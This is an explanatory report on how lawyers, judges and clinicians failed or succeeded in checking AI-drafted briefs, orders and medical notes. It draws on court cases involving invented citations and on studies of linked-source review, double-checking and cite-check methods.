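A motion in limine is a request that a judge keep certain evidence from the jury, and it usually includes a routine passage on the legal standard. In January 2025, Rudwin Ayala of Morgan & Morgan was preparing several of these motions for *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a lawsuit involving a fire. He wrote a draft himself, then uploaded it to MX2.law, which appears to be the firm's own AI platform. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) quotes his requests to the platform, including "add more case law regarding motions in limine", the kind of request that led to more fabricated citations in Naboulsi's experiment. The motions Ayala filed cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist.

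The motions also carried two other lawyers' signatures. T. Michael Morgan, Ayala's supervisor, had suggested one term to exclude and otherwise took no part. Taly Goody was local counsel, a lawyer based in the area who appears in a case alongside lawyers from elsewhere. Neither seems to have received a copy of the motions before Ayala filed them, which left him as the only person who could have checked the cases. He said he had never used AI in this way before.

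The judge thought that Morgan and Goody could have spotted the problem just by reading the motions. None of the invented citations gave the page that supposedly supported the argument. Citations to unpublished decisions gave only the year, whereas Westlaw and Lexis insert the full date when a lawyer copies a citation from them. But whether these clues appear depends on the tool. Four of the five false citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*, filed less than four months later, had a Westlaw number, a page and a full date, so no reader could have told from the format that they were invented.

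Walmart raised the possible use of AI a week after Ayala filed the motions. Ayala said he first learned that the cases were questionable eight days later, from the judge's order to show cause. Walmart's warning was accurate and had been on the docket all that time, but none of the three lawyers had acted on it.

The same division of labour failed on both sides of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi contract dispute over legal fees brought by a lawyer, Tom Withers. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and local counsel who also signed them. In December 2025 the judge, unprompted by the parties, raised suspicions about the citations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Order to Show Cause* (2025).

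The same court's *Sanctions Order* (2026) recounts what emerged at a hearing. Kathryn Williams, for the city, had used an AI tool for research, and Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, had used a program called First Drafts to write the brief. Neither verified the results. The two local lawyers, Shauncey Ridgeway and Mark McClinton, admitted they had not reviewed the filings and said they did not know their colleagues had used AI. The judge called the case "a prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubberstamp", according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*.

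The opposing lawyers in this case apparently missed each other's invented citations, although an opponent normally has the strongest motive to check a brief's authorities. The city's request for judgment without a trial cited an invented *Miller v. City of Greenville*. Wilson's response apparently did not mention the problem, and cited two invented cases of its own. The city's challenge to a claim for fees cited three more. All four lawyers said they learned of the invented cases from the judge's order, which came five weeks after the first of these briefs.

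The judge's search had missed some of the errors. Ridgeway then arranged a review of every citation in the filings made for Withers since the case reached that court. The review found misrepresentations of law in several other filings, including a fake quotation, and a second appearance of one of the invented cases.

Local counsel may have little opportunity to check a brief. In the Delaware case, the judge spared the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute. The Mississippi judge fined local counsel on both sides, but less than the people who had written the briefs.

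### An outline passed between two firms

*Lacey v. State Farm* is the best documented of these cases because the order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) has the lawyers' sworn declarations and versions of the brief attached. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jackie Lacey in her suit against the insurer State Farm. In April 2025 they wrote a ten-page brief arguing that State Farm was withholding documents without good reason. They submitted it to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed as special master to settle such disputes.

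Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was about to start a trial in another case and had no time to write the brief. He did some research with Google's Gemini, CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool. On 9 April he emailed K&L Gates an outline with case citations but did not mention the AI tools.

Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, turned the outline into a brief. He searched Westlaw for further cases and confirmed that each was valid and supported his point. But he did not check the cases already in the outline, because he used to work at Ellis George and believed that Copeland's citations would already have been cite-checked. Vahedy's partner Ryan Keech gave what he called "high-level comments" on the draft and did not check the citations. On 13 April Copeland said that his firm would finalise and file the brief. Keech presumed that this would include a cite-check, while Copeland assumed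 that someone had already done one.

Nobody had. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

K&L Gates blocked CoCounsel and similar tools for lawyers who had not completed the firm's training, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access. The block seems to have worked as intended, but the false citations reached them by email from a colleague they trusted.

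Wilner found the errors himself on the day he received the brief. Both sides had filed at the same time, so State Farm's brief could not have pointed them out. A long quotation from *National Steel Products v. Superior Court* interested him, but the words were not in the decision when he opened it on Westlaw. He couldn't find *Booth v. Allstate* at all. At about four o'clock he emailed the lawyers about these two authorities. Two hours later they filed a new version, which dealt with both but still had about half a dozen other AI errors. Vahedy's covering email said the two references had been "inadvertently included".

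Keech later said he had been confident that the problem was limited to the two authorities Wilner had identified, and that formatting and uploading trouble had probably caused it. Lawyers are used to such mistakes, which affect one citation and don't suggest that others are wrong. An invented case is different because the tool that produced it may well have invented others in the same document. Wilner thought that filing the second version without disclosing the use of AI was perhaps the worst part of the affair.

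He then ordered either Copeland or Keech to review every citation personally. Both did, and so did Vahedy. Their three lists of errors are almost identical, and each gives page 477 for a passage from *National Steel* that Wilner had found on page 483. Copeland acknowledged that he had compared findings with his colleagues. That was a sensible way to avoid missing anything, but it means the lists are not independent, so their agreement on page 477 is poor evidence that it is right.

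### Reviews that missed the error

In the cases above, nobody looked up the false authorities before filing, but in *Concord v. Anthropic* the lawyers opened the source and still missed the error.

Music publishers are suing Anthropic over its model Claude's use of song lyrics. In 2025 Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, submitted an expert declaration by Ms Chen on how many of Claude's conversations the company should hand over as a sample. A footnote cited an article in *The American Statistician*. Dukanovic (2025), one of Anthropic's lawyers, described in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* how the citation went wrong. An associate at the firm had found a real and relevant article through Google, and Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors.

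The team that reviewed the declaration clicked on the link, read the article and confirmed that it supported what Chen had written. They corrected the volume and page numbers in the footnote but did not notice that the title and authors were wrong. They also missed two smaller errors from the same formatting, which had changed *Computing Necessary Sample Size* to *Sample Size Estimation* and the company name Windward Environmental to Lower Windward Environmental.

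The reviewers had read the article, which is the most demanding part of a cite-check. They may have missed the errors in its title and authors because they already knew which article the footnote meant and used the citation only as a link. A reader who knew only the title and authors given in the footnote would have searched for an article that does not exist. The publishers' lawyers told the judge at a hearing that the article appeared to be invented.

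Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was not satisfied with Dukanovic's account. She wrote in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) that it was "not clear" how a manual check could have missed a complete change of title. She accepted that the error was less grave than it first appeared because a person had found a real article, but she struck the paragraph that relied on it. In Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers objected that Anthropic was playing down false information in a sworn document by calling it "an honest citation mistake".

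Review also failed at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms on Wall Street, but the firm's explanation is much less detailed. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. Nine days later, partner Andrew Dietderich wrote to the bankruptcy judge to correct the motion (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al*, 2026). Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had pointed out the errors, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*.

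In a passage quoted in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026), Dietderich said that the people who prepared the motion had not followed the firm's AI policy and that the firm's ordinary citation review had then missed the errors. The firm already had two compulsory training modules and an instruction in its office manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". The letter listed about 40 corrections to the motion and related documents, for errors such as wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that did not appear in the cited cases.

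Some of the errors that the review missed seem to have come wholly or partly from people, so the convincing appearance of AI text can't be the whole explanation. A reviewer who compared each citation with its source would have caught both the human errors and the AI ones. Haste may have contributed, since this was an emergency motion. But Dietderich's explanation doesn't identify the lawyer who used AI or the tool, or describe what the reviewers did. They may have skipped the sources, or opened them and overlooked the differences, as the team at Latham & Watkins did.

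### False citations in judges' orders

Morgan, the supervisor in *Wadsworth*, told the court that the risk of a judge relying on invented cases was "a nauseatingly frightening thought" (Morgan (2025), in *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*). Wilner nearly relied on invented cases in *Lacey*. He was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities in the brief and looked them up only because he wanted to learn more. He might not have checked them if the argument had been familiar.

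In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial judge signed an order refusing to reopen a divorce that relied on two court decisions that do not exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order. When the wife pointed out the false cases on appeal, the husband's lawyer responded with a brief that cited more of them. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside and sent the case back to the trial court. The appeals court suspected that AI had produced the citations but did not establish which tool, if any, the lawyer had used.

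The same thing happened later in a Georgia murder case, through a prosecutor's proposed order. Judges usually ask the side that is going to win for a proposed order, and by then they have little reason to check that side's authorities again. The losing side has a strong incentive to check them but may not get a proper chance until the appeal.

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders containing errors made in their own offices. Senator Chuck Grassley released their letters of explanation that October. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research on a ruling in a securities case, without permission and against the office's policy. The ruling included false quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order that temporarily blocked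 a state law. The order named parties who were not in the case and attributed statements to people whose testimony was not in the record.

Lawyers in the two cases noticed the errors and alerted the judges. Both judges wrote that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. If so, these cases show that even a court can skip a review, but we can't tell from them how well judges and their clerks catch false citations when they do review a draft.

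### How checks disappeared between colleagues

The motions in *Johnson v. Dunn* had four lawyers' names on them and those in *Wadsworth* had three, yet nobody had verified the cited cases in either. Each lawyer had a plausible reason to leave the job to someone else. Cranford deferred to a supervisor, Lunsford relied on an earlier review, and Vahedy and Copeland each expected the other's firm to have done it. Two reviewers who rely on each other in this way will find no errors, whereas they would find some if each checked a random half of the citations.

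The supervisors who did read a draft mostly read it for its argument. Lunsford looked at facts and headings, and Keech commented on the scope of the request and its examples. This is a reasonable use of a senior lawyer's time if a junior lawyer has read the sources. But it works poorly for AI-drafted text, because an invented case normally fits the argument very well, which gives a reader who is focused on the argument less reason to question it.

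When the filings went in, the co-signers in *Johnson v. Dunn*, *Wadsworth*, *Lacey* and *Withers* also did not know that their colleagues had used AI. Disclosure would probably have helped in *Lacey*. Vahedy was already checking the cases he had found himself, and he might also have checked an outline if he had known that it came partly from Gemini. But disclosure alone would not have been enough. Reeves, Ayala, Williams and Wilson knew that an AI tool had supplied their citations, and none of them looked the cases up.

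### Limits of the court record

Somebody caught each of these errors after filing. The court record doesn't show the invented cases that lawyers delete before filing, so these examples can't show how often ordinary review succeeds. They also don't prove that trusting a colleague's citations usually leads to errors. Butler Snow's lawyers seem to have trusted each other's citations for years, and the audit of their 330 filings found no other invented authority.

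Misplaced trust between colleagues may also be less common than these cases suggest. Most of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample worked alone or in small firms, and solo lawyers have no colleagues to rely on. The most detailed accounts tend to come from larger firms, which have more people to question and can afford an outside investigation.

Because they were facing sanctions, the lawyers also had an interest in describing their errors as inadvertent or as someone else's responsibility. Wilson told the Mississippi judge that she had not known AI could invent cases, but the judge did not believe her. In April 2026 a bankruptcy court sanctioned Wilson over two more filings with nonexistent cases and statutes. She had submitted both about two months after the hearing in *Withers*.

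Admissions that made a lawyer look worse are easier to believe. Cranford gained nothing by saying that he did not normally check his supervisors' citations, nor did Lunsford by admitting that he had only scanned the motion. Lunsford's claim that Reeves had never before given him an unverified citation in more than ten years is weaker because, as the judge pointed out, Lunsford described no way of knowing this. The later audit is consistent with his claim, but it covered only about two of those years and could not show whether Reeves had verified the citations that turned out to be real.

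Even an honest lawyer may not know why an error was missed. Dukanovic could report that the reviewers had opened the article, but could not explain why they missed the different title at the top.

| Case | Who drafted the document | What the AI tool supplied | Why the check failed | Who found the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Cranford, with additions by Reeves | Five false citations | Cranford trusted a supervisor; Lunsford read facts and headings | Opposing lawyers |
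| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* | Ayala | Eight invented cases | Two co-signers never saw the motions | Opposing lawyers, then the judge |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* | Vahedy, from Copeland's outline | Invented cases and quotations | Each firm assumed the other had checked | The special master |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* | An expert and Latham & Watkins | Wrong title and authors for a real article | Reviewers checked the content but not the title and authors | Opposing lawyers |
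| *Prince Global Holdings* | Unnamed lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell | False citations and quotations | Citation review missed them, for unknown reasons | Opposing lawyers |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* | Williams for the city, Wilson for Withers | Six citations to invented cases | Local counsel signed without reviewing | The judge |
| *Shahid v. Esaam* | Apparently the husband's lawyer | Two invented cases, if AI was the source | The judge signed the order with the false cases in it | The wife's side, on appeal |
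| Judge Neals's ruling | The judge's office, with an intern's research | False quotations and misreported outcomes | The draft went out before review | Lawyers in the case |
| Judge Wingate's order | A law clerk | Wrong parties and false testimony | The draft went out before review | Lawyers for the state |

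## Checks made by people

Someone checking an AI draft can reread it or compare it with its source. Rereading relies on what the reader already knows. It can expose contradictions and impossible values, and a doctor rereading a note will probably notice a temperature of 13.7°C. It works poorly for plausible errors about something the reader has forgotten or never knew. To catch those, the reader has to check the draft against the transcript, the patient's record or the cited case.

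| Check | What the reviewer does | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | Reads the draft through | Contradictions, impossible values, anything the reader remembers differently | Plausible false statements, forgotten details |
| Following source links | Clicks on a sentence and reads the transcript passage behind it | Fabrications and misstatements | Most omissions, and anything that happened in silence |
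| Reading the whole transcript | Compares the full conversation with the note | Fabrications, misstatements and omissions | Speech recognition errors, unless the audio survives |
| Cite-check | Opens every cited authority | Invented cases, false quotations, misstated holdings | Missing authorities, false statements about the facts |
| Independent second reading | Goes to the source without knowing the first reader's answer | The first reader's slips | Errors in the source itself |
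| Patient review | Reads the signed note | Wrong history, wrong medicines, events that never happened | Errors the patient can't recognise |

### Links from a draft to its transcript

Some AI scribes make it quicker to check a note against the conversation. Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* explains that a clinician can highlight any text in the note, see the transcript passage it came from and play the audio. If a sentence has no basis in the conversation, the clinician should find no matching passage, or one about something else.

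Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, tested this kind of link with twenty lay readers, including patients. They answered questions about medical notes using summaries that contained real GPT-4 errors. For half of the questions, they could hover over a phrase in the summary to highlight the matching passage in the note. They answered 70% of the questions correctly with the links (28 of 40) and 12.5% without them (5 of 40). They were also faster with the links, but about equally confident either way, so without the links they had little idea how often they were wrong.

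This is a large effect, but clinicians signing notes may not get the same benefit. Each question in the experiment steered the reader towards the part of the summary that was wrong, whereas a clinician has to decide which of 30 sentences to click on. The readers also had no medical training and no memory of the visit, so they had more to gain from the links than a doctor would. Medical experts checked 159 of the links and found that 129 were completely correct and 12 were wrong.

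*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a similar tool that 46 clinicians and medical students tried. The tool summarised several years of a patient's records, and clicking on a sentence opened the original note at the matching line. Participants rated its usability 86 out of 100 on average, and one said it "saves a lot of time". The study doesn't report how many sentences they opened or how many errors they caught. Two of its three authors work for the vendor.

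The tool marked a sentence as "verified" when its wording was similar enough to a line in the source. But "patient reports swelling" and "patient denies swelling" have very similar wording, so the tool could mark a false denial as verified, and a busy clinician might then skip the click that would expose the error.

Companies that sell linked notes could check their usage logs to see how often clinicians open the links. To learn whether the links help, they would also have to give clinicians drafts with known errors, some with links and some without.

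Links are less useful for omissions, because an allergy left out of the summary has no text to click on. Kambhamettu and colleagues' design partly addresses this by letting the reader hold down a key to highlight every source passage the summary used. Whatever stays unhighlighted may be missing from the summary. The experiment didn't test whether readers found omissions this way.

### The three steps of a cite-check

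A full cite-check needs separate steps for invented cases, false quotations and misstated holdings.

To check that a cited case exists, the lawyer looks up the volume and page and confirms that the name, court and year match. A mention in another court's opinion doesn't prove the case is real, because judges quote invented citations when they sanction people for using them. By 5 June 2026, Lexis had put a warning on 889 such decisions and Westlaw on 797, according to UNC Law Library. Both databases have occasionally linked an invented case name to the real decision at the same citation, so a lawyer who follows the link to a real opinion still has to check the name at the top.

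**Quotation.** The lawyer searches the opinion for the exact words and reads the text around them, because the words may come from a dissent or from the court's summary of an argument it went on to reject.

To check that a decision supports the brief, the lawyer reads enough of it to learn who won, on what ground, and whether the court decided the point for which the brief cites it. Steven Howe's brief for John Farris would have failed this check. The lawyer should also check that no later court has overruled the decision.

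Checking that a case exists is quick and suits automated lookup, but checking that it supports the claim can take as long as reading the opinion, so reviewers may stop once they know every case is real. A reviewer who does the hardest step can also miss an easy one, as Latham & Watkins' team did when it read the right article but left the wrong title and authors in the footnote. Ticking off each step separately for every citation would make a missed step less likely.

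The outside audit of Butler Snow's filings shows that lawyers can check thousands of citations if a firm will pay for it. But neither that audit nor the court record shows what share of errors a cite-check catches.

The same steps work for a trial record. In Oscar Sandoval's murder appeal, someone could have checked whether each witness existed, whether the witness had said the words attributed to them, and whether the testimony supported the argument.

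### Where the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% came from

O'Kane and colleagues attribute the fall in clinically significant errors to human review, but the fall itself comes from a study of dictated notes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software produced the first version of each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with the original recording.

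| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists accounted for about 95% of the fall in the number of errors, and doctors then roughly halved what was left. Most ambient scribes send the draft straight to the clinician, without a transcriptionist, so the full drop is weak evidence about them. The fall from 14.7% to 7.8% is closer to what a signing doctor contributes, although doctors might catch a different share of errors in a rougher draft.

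The transcriptionists also had an easier task than someone checking an AI scribe. They only had to make the text match one person's dictation, so they could not have caught a doctor dictating a normal examination that never happened. The study may slightly overstate their accuracy, because the people who made the reference transcripts from the audio could see the transcriptionists' versions.

One dangerous error that survived review looked like an ordinary order. A doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "as needed" for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. This left a complete order for the patient to take an opioid every four hours.

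### Second readers

A second reader adds most by making an independent check, which means going to the source without first hearing the expected answer. If a colleague hands over a syringe and says "this should be 5 ml", the check is primed. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, advises the second nurse to compare the dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check.

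Whether the second reader checks independently could make a large difference. Suppose each of two readers catches 60% of errors. If they work independently and the errors one misses are unrelated to the errors the other misses, together they will miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If the second reader trusts the first instead of checking, they will miss 40%. Real pairs would probably fall in between, because an error that one reader misses is often hard for another to spot.

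Hospitals have used double checks for decades, and many require two nurses to check children's medicines. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses, 3,563 of which required a double check. Nurses made a primed check for 92.5% of these 3,563 doses and an independent check for only 1.0%, or 36 doses. The other 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. Among the doses that required it, double-checking made no significant difference to the number of errors or their potential severity.

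This is strong evidence that a rule requiring two people to check will mostly produce primed checks, and fairly good evidence that primed checks achieve little. But 36 is too few to show whether independent checks work. In simulations with planted errors, pairs of nurses checking independently have caught more errors than nurses working alone, but only the experienced nurses benefited. An earlier review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence that double checking is better than single checking, partly because most studies hadn't recorded which kind of check the nurses made.

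Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check a dose even though the rules didn't require it. Nurses may check more carefully when something worries them. But the nurses who volunteered for extra checks may also have been more careful anyway, so the result doesn't prove that optional checks are better.

Lawyers make primed checks too, as Lunsford did with the motion that Reeves had already gone through. A partner who wants an independent check could give an associate the list of propositions and citations and ask what each case decided, without saying who had worked on the document. For a clinical note, the second reader needs the transcript or recording. Without either, a colleague who wasn't in the room can only reread the draft.

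### What patients find

Patients can check their notes because they were at the visit and know their own history. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 136,815 American patients with online access to their notes, and 29,656 responded. One in five respondents who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of those who found one considered it serious. The most serious mistakes included wrong diagnoses, medicines and test results, notes about another patient, and confusion between left and right. Some patients also reported mistakes in the physical examination section.

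Other studies have found similar complaints. In *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, 590 of 1,655 comments (35.7%) concerned errors, corrections, missing information or disagreement. One patient wrote, "It’s the left foot, not the right as it says in the note." Some respondents in *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* said their records listed operations they had never had.

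These are patients' reports, and nobody checked them against recordings. Fewer than a quarter of the people Bell and colleagues contacted responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more willing to respond. The survey also predates AI scribes. It is still good evidence that patients notice errors in notes that clinicians have signed, which takes almost no clinician time until someone has to deal with the correction.

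Patient review can't replace a check before signing. It usually happens after the clinician has signed the note, when a pharmacist or another doctor may already have acted on it. It also depends on patients reading their notes and feeling able to complain.

### Having less to check

A clinic can also reduce the number of statements that need checking, most clearly in the examination section. If the clinician hasn't spoken any findings aloud, the software could leave the section empty instead of filling it with normal ones. The clinician would then have to type in whatever was examined, but a blank is easier to notice than an invented "abdomen soft". The rewritten prompt in Asgari and colleagues' study provides some evidence that this reduces fabrication. The benefit disappears if the clinician fills the blank with an all-normal macro.

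A clinician can also describe the examination aloud while doing it, so that the note can be checked against the findings in the transcript. O'Kane and colleagues recommend restating key details aloud for this reason. In dentistry, they suggest naming a tooth in two ways, as "LR6" and "lower right first permanent molar", so that one misheard letter doesn't lead someone to the wrong side of the mouth.

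Marking an unknown value is safer than guessing it, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will fill it in. When the transcriptionists in Zhou and colleagues' study couldn't make out a word, they typed question marks around a blank for the doctor to complete. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still had such marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. One note recorded that the doctor had found no foreign "??__??". A later reader can still see the gap and ask about it, but would have no reason to question a plausible invented word.

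Another recommendation is to review each note before seeing the next patient, while the conversation is fresh. The research on memory supports this, especially for catching omissions. But doctors often wait. In Zhou and colleagues' study, they signed half of the notes at least 23 hours after the corrected text came back, and one after 146 days. Reviewing between patients also means longer or fewer appointments, and a doctor who is already running late may only glance at the note.

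Planting errors in drafts would show how well people review them, as Biro's experiment did with draft messages. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which staff handled an opioid order with built-in hazards. They found or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, but only 55% noticed an allergy in the record, and only 55% noticed the wrong drug. Physicians were better at spotting the allergy, and nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates. Hospitals can use such results to decide what to teach each group of staff.

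A hospital could plant errors in AI drafts in the same way, provided the software reliably removed them before the note entered the record. Judging one doctor would take many planted errors. A doctor who catches 15 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%, and at one planted error a week, that test would take about five months. Pooling results across a department would be quicker. Planting a fake case in a legal brief is riskier, because if the reviewer misses it and nobody removes it, the firm will file a brief that cites a case the firm made up.

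### Rules and certificates

The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' association, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. It advises lawyers to review AI output, including the citations, before filing it and to correct misstatements of law and fact. It also mentions failure to include controlling authority, which checking the citations in a draft would not reveal. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

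In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court went further and amended the state's court rules (No. SC2026-0673). According to UNC Law Library, filings must now include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This clearly covers invented cases. "Accurately cited" could also cover false quotations and misstated holdings, but a lawyer in a hurry might take it to mean only that the volume and page numbers are right.

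Some judges order filers to attach a copy of every authority they cite. Having to get the copies makes it hard for a lawyer to skip checking that each case exists, and the judge or opponent can then check quotations easily. A copy from a chatbot doesn't show that a case exists, though. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel ordered the lawyers to file the decisions they had cited, and they filed fake opinions that ChatGPT had written. The order still helped, because it gave the judge something to examine. Such orders do less about misstated holdings, because a lawyer can attach a case without reading it.

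NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to make sure users review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. It also asks them to train staff, audit their notes and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Other countries have similar guidance. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents, 13 of them directly about AI scribes, and found agreement on the clinician's duty to check but much less on how to do it or where the time would come from. Atiku recommends that future guidance define a reasonable check and set aside protected time for it.

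A certificate may do little to change lawyers' behavior. Lawyers in federal court already certify their filings by signing them under Rule 11, yet the local counsel in *Withers* signed briefs they had not reviewed. Hospitals have had the same trouble with signatures. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two nurses had to sign for each medicine. Primed checking developed as a way to get both signatures, and the researchers call it "performative at best". One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it’s still right today", and saw little point in repeating the whole process.

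Certificates are easier to justify when people represent themselves, as they do in most of the US cases in Charlotin's database. Many of them may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and a line on the form asking them to confirm that every case they cite exists could be their first warning. A certificate also makes it harder for lawyers to claim they didn't know they had to check. That mainly helps a court assign blame, although the prospect of blame may make some lawyers more careful.

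The nurses' example suggests that a rule will work better if it requires something that is hard to produce without checking. A copy of a case from a legal database is much harder to produce that way than a signature. Software can also enforce part of a rule. Atiku describes guidance from Ontario that requires scribes to flag text nobody has reviewed and block its disclosure until someone has. This would stop a completely unread draft from leaving the clinic, but a clinician could still clear the flag with a click. Researchers could test Florida's rule the same way as sanctions, by sampling filings from before and after the change.

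### The time that checking takes

Critics of AI drafting argue that careful checking could use up the time the tools save, and the measured savings are small enough to make this plausible. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* summarises a randomised trial of 238 outpatient physicians in which an AI scribe called Nabla cut documentation time by 9.5% compared with usual care. The average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds (Medical Economics, 2026). A second product, Microsoft's DAX, produced no significant reduction.

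Larger studies have had similar results. RheumNow (2026) reports that AI scribes were associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day at five American hospitals, a fall of 10%. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, concludes that the savings are real but vary a lot, and that the studies are generally of low quality. Ekstrom also cites nearly 16,000 hours saved in ten weeks at Kaiser Permanente, which comes to about 14 minutes a week for each of more than 7,000 physicians.

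Checks against a source can take much longer than that per note:

| Task | Time | Where measured |
|---|---|---|
| Editing one AI draft | 4.5 minutes on average | Simulation cited by O'Kane and colleagues |
| Checking one flagged error in a note | 2 minutes (median) | Clinician in Fox and colleagues' audit |
| Answering one question about a faulty summary | 1.8 minutes with links, 2.9 without | Lay readers in Kambhamettu and colleagues' study |
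| Checking a 150-word summary and its links against a 300-word source | 10–25 minutes | Medical experts in the same study |
| Double-checking one dose | 6.4 minutes on average | Nurses in Westbrook and colleagues' study |

If checking one statement takes two minutes, it uses up the time Nabla saved on about three notes, so a clinician who checked every line would be better off writing the note by hand.

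The trial's times already include whatever reviewing the doctors did, so ordinary use can save time overall. It is unclear what would happen if clinics asked for more checking. Doctors have also long spent time correcting software. In AHRQ's *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, clinicians estimated spending one to three minutes per patient fixing dictated notes.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports on a study of 146,000 conversations from a large rural health system, which found that AI drafts often differed from what a clinician would write. The researchers warned that editing a draft could take longer than writing from scratch. But a co-author, the family doctor Tim Burdick, said that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only when the physician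 changes less than 30% of it. The team measured how much text would need editing but has not yet measured how long the editing takes, so neither the warning nor the 25% figure has firm support.

Lawyers have to check the citations in any brief, so not all of that work is extra work caused by AI. But a firm that drafts with a chatbot can't rely on somebody having already read the cases, as it can when it reuses paragraphs from its earlier briefs. Under Formal Opinion 512, lawyers who charge by the hour may bill for the time they spend reviewing an AI draft but not for the hours the tool saved, so the client may get a smaller discount than expected.

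### A note and an argument, line by line

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about a cough, and an AI scribe drafts this fictitious note.

| Line in the draft | What happened | What would expose an error |
|---|---|---|
| Dry cough for three weeks, worse at night | The patient said this | No error |
| Denies fever, chest pain and weight loss | The doctor never asked about weight | A link, or a search of the transcript for "weight" |
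| No known allergies | She said penicillin once brought her out in a rash | Her record, or reading the transcript |
| Lungs clear, heart sounds regular, abdomen soft | The doctor listened to her chest in silence and didn't examine her abdomen | Only the doctor's or patient's memory |
| Takes lisinopril 10 mg daily | The patient said this | No error |
| Lisinopril stopped, losartan started | The doctor said they might switch after an X-ray | Reading the linked sentence in full |
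| Advised to return if symptoms worsen | Nobody gave this advice | A link that leads nowhere |
| (Nothing) | She had coughed up blood once | Memory, or reading the whole transcript |

Every line in the draft would look normal in a note about a cough. A search of the transcript for "allergy" would find nothing, because the patient never used the word, and a hurried doctor could take that as confirmation that the draft was right. The link for the change of medicine would lead to a sentence that names the right drug, so the doctor would have to notice the word "might" to catch the error.

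At two minutes a line, checking all seven lines would take 14 minutes, about three times as long as the physicians in the trial spent writing a note without AI. The doctor could instead focus on the lines that could do most harm, which here are the allergy and the change of medicine. O'Kane and colleagues recommend a similar checklist, as yet untested, covering diagnosis, medication, units, consent and advice on when to seek help. Before opening the draft, the doctor could also write down the most worrying thing the patient said, which would help them notice that the draft left out the blood. A template that left the examination blank would remove the false line about the abdomen, but the doctor would have to type "lungs clear".

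Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a page arguing that a trial judge was wrong to exclude a report. Letters stand in for the case names.

| Statement in the argument | What the source shows | What would expose an error |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals courts review such rulings for abuse of discretion (Case A) | Case A states this rule | No error |
| A party must object promptly (Case B) | Case B does not exist | Existence step |
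| A quotation about fairness (Case C) | Case C states the rule in different words | Quotation step |
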